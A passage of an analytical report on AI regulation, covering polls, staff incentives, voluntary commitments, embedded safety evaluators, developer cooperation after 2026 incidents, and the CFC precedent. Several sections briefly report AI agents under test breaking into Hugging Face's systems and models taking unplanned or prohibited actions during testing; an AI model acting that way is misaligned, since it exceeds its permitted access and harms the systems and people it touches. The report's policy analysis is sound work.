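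Accusations of regulatory capture can serve a company's interests. A forum post on *reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can oppose a rule by claiming that it would favour big companies. Wei and colleagues also question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The firm may still be right about the effect on start-ups. Groups other than AI developers could also benefit from capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others. These groups might press a central AI regulator for protection.

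### What a convincing test would need

A researcher would first need a standard for the public interest that did not depend on the outcome. For California, one candidate is the report that Newsom requested from academics after his veto. SB 53 covers all three subjects on which the report recommended rules, so by that standard legislators did not move away from the public interest when they passed the law without audits. A critic could object that industry influences academics too, in which case the researcher would need to examine who funded them or use several independent panels.

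The next step would be to compare successive drafts of a rule with what each group had requested, including the requests that failed. Companies that got 10 of the 20 changes they asked for might look powerful, but not if campaign groups also got 10 of 20. The people judging whether a change weakened the rule should not know who had asked for it. Tran and colleagues report that large computational studies of this kind, in other areas of regulation, have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

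Even a close match would not show that a company caused a change. Newsom had just vetoed a stricter bill, so SB 53's sponsor had reason to write a weaker one whatever companies told him. A researcher would have to check whether the companies had influenced the governor, using records of meetings, internal emails, or interviews with the staff who drafted the text. If legislators in several states considered the same clause and weakened it only where companies had lobbied against it, that would be much better evidence than one state's history. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because companies may choose to lobby where they expect to win.

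The FRONTIER Act could provide a good test if Congress passes it, because federal regulations would set the minimum requirements for safety plans. Researchers could compare the proposed and final regulations clause by clause and check each change against the comments. But they would miss any influence companies had before the proposal appeared. One of the European experts told Wei that this early stage may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like.

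## What the public and AI company staff want

Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules, so researchers can also use public opinion to judge whether industry has turned a law away from the public interest. But most polls do not show which rules people want, or whether they care enough to change their votes. The views of AI company staff are a different kind of evidence, because staff know the technology well and many would lose money if development slowed.

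### An experiment in seven countries

People who tell a pollster that AI needs regulation may want protection from accidents, distrust technology companies, or hope for an international agreement, and their answer alone does not show which. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) separated these motives with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

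They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

- the purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI";
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
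- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Safety and innovation proposals were equally likely to come from a government and equally likely to be international. So if people chose safety proposals more often, it was because of the safety aim, not the other two features.

People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only 2.9 points each. From these figures, one would expect people to choose a proposal with all three popular features about 59% of the time, and one with none about 41%.

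The table shows the effects by country, in percentage points. A negative number means that people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
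| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The paper claims that people prefer safety in all seven countries, but the evidence for China and India is weak. Neither result is statistically significant in the main analysis, although both are without the weights that correct for unrepresentative samples. The American preference for international rules and the South African preference for firms could also be due to chance.

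Americans cared much more about the purpose of a rule than about who wrote it. Based on the study's figures, they would choose a national safety rule written by technology firms about 57% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by the government 43% of the time. A company could therefore satisfy some of the people who say they want regulation by making credible safety commitments of its own.

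Even the small overall preference for government may be partly a product of the survey. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, which implies that respondents started with almost no preference between governments and firms. Their preference for safety did not change significantly across the sets.

The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and the preference for government 8.6 points stronger, among people with high incomes, a university education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. Legislators and company executives mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance. Left-right ideology made little difference to people's choices.

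The experiment measured people's priorities rather than how strongly they feel. On a scale from 1 to 7, a safety aim raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points, and even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint. None of the proposals mentioned a drawback, such as higher prices or slower medical research. The study also did not ask about frontier models, and people's views on facial recognition by the police may be a poor guide to their views on a model that escapes its developer's control.

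### What Americans say about slowing down

American polls from the autumn of 2026 are more relevant to frontier safety. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

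Support for a pause depends on the alternatives a pollster offers. In a Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A Quinnipiac University poll also offered a slowdown. Only 30% wanted a pause until someone could assess the models' safety, while 47% wanted to slow down for the same reason, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Many people who prefer a pause to continuing would probably accept a milder measure.

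Few people want to stop AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September, reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, and that most also want development to slow down. These answers conflict unless China slows down too, but people can choose both when a poll asks about each goal separately. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation when they had to choose.

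Fear of extinction also varies with the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people in that poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

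Politicians can respond to public concern about AI by addressing job losses, without regulating frontier models. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A legislator who voted for retraining programmes and against the FRONTIER Act could claim to have acted on one of the public's two main concerns.

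Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The near tie between the states and Congress gives neither side of the preemption dispute much support. Women and voters under 30 were more cautious than others about the speed of development but also more likely to leave oversight to the industry, so caution does not always mean support for government rules.

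### How much AI matters in a vote

Salience is how much weight an issue has when people decide how to vote. A voter who supports strict safety rules may still choose a candidate who opposes them if the voter prefers that candidate's economic plan.

More than half of voters in the November midterms called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and in the exit poll results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten named government corruption and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

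The difference between support and salience is clearest among Republican voters. Most of them opposed a new local data center, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The exit poll cannot show how many votes the issue changed. CBS News says that opposition to data centers helped Democrats because most opponents voted Democratic, but many of them would have done so anyway.

Views on data centers are also a poor proxy for views on frontier safety. Even the local ballot measures against data centers are less uniform than they appear. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only added zoning rules or an approval process. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, but these facts do not depend on its politics.

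AI probably became a more important issue to the public during 2026. It was still a low priority in the survey cited by Fortune, but was rising quickly. Opposition to local data centers rose from 65% in March to 72% in late September in Quinnipiac's polls, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The September poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the rise is probably real, though the polls measured opinion and not how people would vote.

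Most voters already favored caution before the Hugging Face hack. In the Fox News survey, eight in ten preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, 77% of people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a slowdown or a pause, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. If public pressure helped the bills of 2026, it was more likely because people paid more attention to AI than because they had become more cautious. In Culpepper's theory, greater public attention to an issue weakens business.

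A survey that repeats the same questions could test this better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers two such rounds, with about 1,300 adults in February and March and about 1,300 more in June and July. Another round after the election could show whether concern jumped after the summer's incidents or continued an earlier trend.

Politicians may also struggle to benefit from public concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better. A party could try to win these voters with a clear position on safety, or conclude that they will vote based on other issues.

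### Whether officials listen

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations in which the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments. The American consultation was about models whose weights are available to anyone, a central issue for frontier safety.

Few people responded. Australia received 510 submissions, Colombia received 73, and the United States received 326, or about one for every million people in the country. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but 36% of the Australian submissions that the government published. In Colombia, more than half of the responses came from academics. Australia also held meetings and a virtual town hall, with 549 places filled in total, but did not publish who attended.

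Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries did little to publicise the consultations and did not appear responsive to the comments they received. This is good evidence that commenters had little reason to feel heard, but weaker evidence that their comments had no influence, because officials can change their minds without explaining why.

Following the comments also might not have meant following public opinion. Anonymous commenters in the United States strongly favoured open models, whereas most people in later polls wanted development to slow down. People usually answer a technical consultation because they care about one side of the issue. Random-sample polls include people who care less, many of whom may never have heard of model weights. Neither method shows what the public would want after learning about a specific bill.

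### What staff risk by speaking out

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with interviews of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI, 43 of them founders or chief executives. The public worried more about losing control of AI, while the influential figures put more stress on regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that these figures stressed regulation to distract from their interest in profit. Interviews can't establish that motive, and Time's journalists tailored their questions to each person, which partly determined what subjects came up.

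Ordinary staff have less control over company policy than these leaders, but many own shares in their employer. In July 2026, AI company staff published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the companies endorsed. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a public warning about extinction. If staff ask for restraint that would lower the value of their own shares, their behavior seems to contradict an interest-based explanation.

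But staff also have an interest in staying alive. A hypothetical employee with $2 million in shares might expect a slowdown to cut their value by 10%, or $200,000. If she values her own life at $10 million and thinks the slowdown would reduce her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than two percentage points, she gains from it. Her interest depends on her belief about the risk, as a developer's does in the model of shared exposure. A colleague in the same position who expects a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points would lose.

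An employee's conscience, her colleagues' opinion of her and her employer's likely reaction affect whether she signs a letter far more than her expected financial loss or gain in safety. If one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 10,000, her expected financial loss is $20, and her expected gain in safety is similarly small. When her employer endorses the same letter, signing carries little risk. A signature is therefore reasonable evidence of what an employee believes, or wants others to think she believes, but poor evidence that she would accept a large loss.

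The signatories also chose themselves. Staff who disagreed with the letter had no reason to sign it, and some who agreed may not have signed because they feared for their careers. The companies' staff are also self-selected, because a company known for caution attracts researchers who worry about AI, while people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid the bias in who signs, though it would still miss people who refused to join. If it included a question about shareholdings, researchers could also check whether staff with more to lose were less willing to support a binding rule.

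An employee who resigns gives up a salary and usually any unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. That is much more than an employee gives up by signing, so Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincere belief than a signature is. But someone with experience at a leading developer can often find another well-paid job. One researcher also cannot represent the thousands of colleagues who stayed.

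Staff can still influence a company's leaders even if they aren't typical of its workforce, as OpenAI's employees may have done before Greg Brockman stopped funding Leading the Future. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so even executives who think the danger is small have a commercial reason to support safety rules that those researchers want.

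## Cooperation between rival developers before and after the 2026 incidents

Before July 2026, rival AI developers cooperated mainly by making voluntary promises that nobody checked. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models, Anthropic had delayed its next one, and both had agreed to let in outside evaluators. The two periods differ enough to test the four explanations, but other things besides the hack also changed in 2026.

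### Promises that nobody checked

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

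In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

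A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies might have done the same work without them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a developer that stayed behind the leaders could have met its commitments while doing almost nothing.

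The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large developers share safety information. Olson's theory predicts more cooperation among six companies than among 16. But all six had signed in the first round, so they may have been the most willing from the start.

Companies could also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-scale damage. In the model of shared exposure, a developer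 that fears such damage can drop a promise that binds it alone and still sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

### A common alarm

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that the hack had hurt nobody and cost little. But he worried that similar but more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the accident had been its own. His rivals had some reason to agree. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models took unplanned or prohibited actions during testing, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

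The companies gave up nothing in their early responses. In July they endorsed their employees' open letter about pacing AI development. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had already argued for federal rules in 2024, so this was less of a reversal than it seems.

Amodei published his essay three days later. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with him within 48 hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same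 terms. Elon Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

WLRN names nobody from Meta or Nvidia among the leaders who agreed. Nvidia sells the chips for training runs, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta has to catch up, which is harder if everyone must go slowly. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled clear of the rest. If so, xAI and Google were in much the same position as Meta, yet their leaders did agree. They may have believed Amodei, or they may have seen no harm in expressing support.

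Investors didn't act together either. Andreessen Horowitz's super PAC, Leading the Future, kept campaigning for light regulation that autumn, while other investors were preparing to buy shares in a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Two weeks later, Trump and six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Companies that opposed a slowdown could sign it easily because none of its four layers requires one.

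The accord repeats some weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business, and require public evidence of what companies had done. The White House's later deadline for appointing an auditor is more precise than most of the 2023 wording. But Nvidia, a chip maker, signed the same text as the companies that train frontier models.

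### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October, when it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to examine the information and publish their conclusions.

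Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic relented for METR but not for every evaluator. It is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. That level includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

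On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
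| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Control over findings | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

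Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Goodfire's work will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than an auditor.

Mowshowitz, a writer who favours stricter safety rules, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord may therefore have given OpenAI a way to do less than it had promised. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still widen access.

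Both companies choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, but it may have pleased the company's investors.

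On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed five principles for a federal law, covering risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and the power to block models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities.

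Hours later, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

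### Why rivals match promises instead of making agreements

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so developers that agreed to hold back their next models could face lawsuits even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an antitrust waiver for agreements on the pace of progress. OpenAI has also asked for antitrust protection.

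A developer can admit evaluators or delay its own training on its own, without a waiver, and challenge its rivals to do the same. Amodei describes how recruiting can push rivals to follow. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may partly explain why Altman matched the evaluator promise so quickly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some recruits may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

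Matched promises are fragile because each company can stop when it likes, and its rivals may not notice. The New Indian Express observes that a data center training a new model looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. In November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI argued that a developer slowing down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to confirm publicly that a rival's pause was real.

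Amodei prefers regulation because a law would bind every developer, even those that refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's November plan gives governments no specific role and does not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. The plan would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

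OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between competitors, so it needs antitrust protection more than Amodei's proposed law does. It is also more vulnerable to The American Conservative's charge that "pacing" would create a cartel, because leading companies that set the industry's speed themselves could choose one that suited them. Legislators could also favour those companies, but they would have to do so in public.

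### How far self-interest explains the change

Anthropic called for a slowdown when it had most to gain from one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. If every developer slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. But Anthropic then delayed its own model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would give up nearly half of it. The decision still fits the February policy, which allowed the company to pause when it was well ahead.

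The share offering is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave METR access five weeks before the offering on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81 billion, the most in history. Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after the offering, when bad news could no longer reduce the proceeds. However, the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

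Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay, though the Bulgarian article reports a rise of 5%, perhaps from earlier in the day. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because they may have been reacting to Claude's programming ability. In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic was using Claude to help replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

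Amodei did not ask for protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for both in return. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, and that obeying it should not excuse a company that fails to take reasonable care. Anthropic had also asked for liability in 2024. Fault-based liability might suit a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals, but it would be an odd request from one that only wanted to avoid costs.

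Amodei's acceptance of a federal floor is evidence against the idea that Anthropic helped states write laws mainly to obtain a single national rulebook. The evidence is modest, because Democrats had just won Congress and Trahan had already outlined a floor, so Anthropic probably would not have got a single rulebook anyway. Amodei also allowed for exceptions by writing that states should be free to go further in "most areas".

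The effect on rivals depends on the rule. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, which covers only models that advance the state of the art. A law with that condition would delay the leaders most and give followers time to catch up, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. Shared exposure would also predict the gap between the two waiting periods. Anthropic accepts two weeks alone, but would accept two or three months if its rivals had to wait as well.

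### Fear before the hack and costs after it

Amodei feared AI long before the hack. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", and he recommended a system of testing and auditing. In January 2026 he still thought transparency was the right place for legislation to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June he was complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for the technology.

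His call to slow down, however, came after the hack. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too limited to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says he changed his mind because of the hack and because AI had started to speed up its own development. A belief-based explanation predicts this kind of change when new evidence appears. But the evidence arrived when a slowdown would also suit the leading company, so his account could be sincere but incomplete.

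OpenAI's leaders have a less consistent record. Greg Brockman, who wrote the November proposal with Altman, was a main donor to Leading the Future until September. He may have become more worried about AI. But the proposal gives governments no specific role, so it is also compatible with the light regulation his donations supported.

The sacrifices companies made are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company with purely commercial motives might do much of this anyway, since better security protects its trade secrets. The training delay is harder to explain commercially, although outsiders can't know whether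 the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

The delay is also small compared with the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic made progress twice as fast as a year ago but lost six weeks of the year completely, it would still make about 77% more progress than in the previous year. The actual loss is smaller, because small-scale research has continued, and in November Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI may have lost more time, because its pause stopped both training and testing of its most capable models, but it has not published an estimate.

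### Voters and the president

Public pressure after the hack was probably not the only cause, since the companies did no more in July than endorse a letter. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and Amodei's essay came about two months later, around the time Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought fears of extinction into the news. The proposals of 30 November followed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes an observer who thought voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", and reports that Democratic leaders want a bill. A developer that expected legislation in 2027 had good reason to publish its preferred version first.

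Public pressure therefore helps explain when the companies made their proposals. It explains the content less well, because few voters would have noticed if Amodei had left out liability or the waiting period. It also can't explain what he said in 2023 and January 2026, long before the hack.

Power explains the outcome better than it explains the companies' positions. The heads of several leading developers asked for a slower pace, and some wanted binding rules, but Trump refused and Republicans in Congress mostly followed him, so the companies got a voluntary accord instead. They may have felt some pressure to accept it, because the halt of Anthropic's Fable model in June had given every developer a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

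### Trump's question

The New Indian Express replies that 50 years ago Stigler answered Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. But Stigler explained why industries seek rules that benefit them, whereas Trump was asking about rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Nothing the companies have asked for is likely to cause them serious losses. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A long government order against a company's main model could cause such losses. Amodei wants officials to have the power to stop models, but only under clear procedures and when the risk to society is unacceptable. A developer can also rationally accept a rule that lowers its profits if it expects a rival's accident to cost it more.

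Trump's question is more damaging to the view that the companies are acting from conscience alone. If they had asked for rules they expected to bankrupt them, belief would be almost the only possible explanation. But they asked for rules they could survive, which a company might do out of either fear or calculation.

### Too many causes at once

A before-and-after comparison is weaker here because several things changed at once. Between June and November 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's model, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, AI progress accelerated, Coxon resigned, Anthropic sold its shares and Democrats won Congress. Alberto points out that the timing of Amodei's September essay was ideal. Fear of AI had become mainstream, the hacks had made it concrete, and two American companies were so far ahead that the United States seemed unlikely to lose its lead in a slowdown. Any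 of these conditions could have prompted the essay on its own, and they support different explanations.

There is also no unaffected group of developers to compare with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is the closest comparison. It reported incidents of its own and faced the same voters but did not join the call for a slowdown, so incidents and public concern were not enough by themselves to move every company. But Meta also had a weaker position in the race, and its leaders may see the danger differently, so either interest or belief could explain why it did not join.

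Some of these causes will no longer coincide in 2027. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will end around March if it began when the agreement was signed. If OpenAI then gives evaluators wider access while few voters are paying attention, public pressure will be a poor explanation. Anthropic may also lose its lead. Under its February policy, it would not pause for safety if it had fallen behind, so a costly delay then would be much better evidence of belief than the one it announced as the leader.

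## How other industries with shared risks came to accept regulation

The AI developers' motives in 2026 are hard to separate because so much happened within six months. Nuclear utilities, chemical companies, international banks and makers of ozone-destroying chemicals all shared risks with their competitors. These older industries are easier to study because scholars have interviewed the participants and measured the results, though they still disagree about why the companies accepted common rules.

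### Ozone: profit or science?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, argued against regulation but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

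American sales of CFCs for spray cans collapsed in the 1970s as consumers turned against them and the government restricted their use. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result, while European producers kept selling (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits, but the threat of regulation faded after Ronald Reagan became president and scientists lowered their estimates of the damage to the ozone layer. DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes.

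In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont changed its position in a statement of September 1986. It still saw no immediate danger but thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs", and it backed a treaty to do so. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut production by half. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. The treaty has since halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

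Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, explain the company's change of position mainly by its commercial interests. The two most common CFCs earned little because the industry had too much production capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the laboratories and capital to make them. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, so only governments could create a market for substitutes. Customers also had limited reason to resist, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18.

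DuPont also feared stricter rules at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that committed the agency to a decision on American CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* points out that without a treaty, American companies would have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. DuPont had already lost sales to European producers in this way, so it had good reason to want a treaty that bound them too.

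Peter Haas, who developed the theory of epistemic communities, gives scientists a larger role. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya, argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded the US government and DuPont, and that these two then changed the choices open to everyone else. Some of these scientists worked for DuPont. In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to limit production to existing levels.

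Events in March 1988 support Haas. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes a letter of 4 March in which its chairman told senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international scientific panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its withdrawal from CFCs within days. Its commercial position can hardly have changed in that time, so the new evidence better explains the decision.

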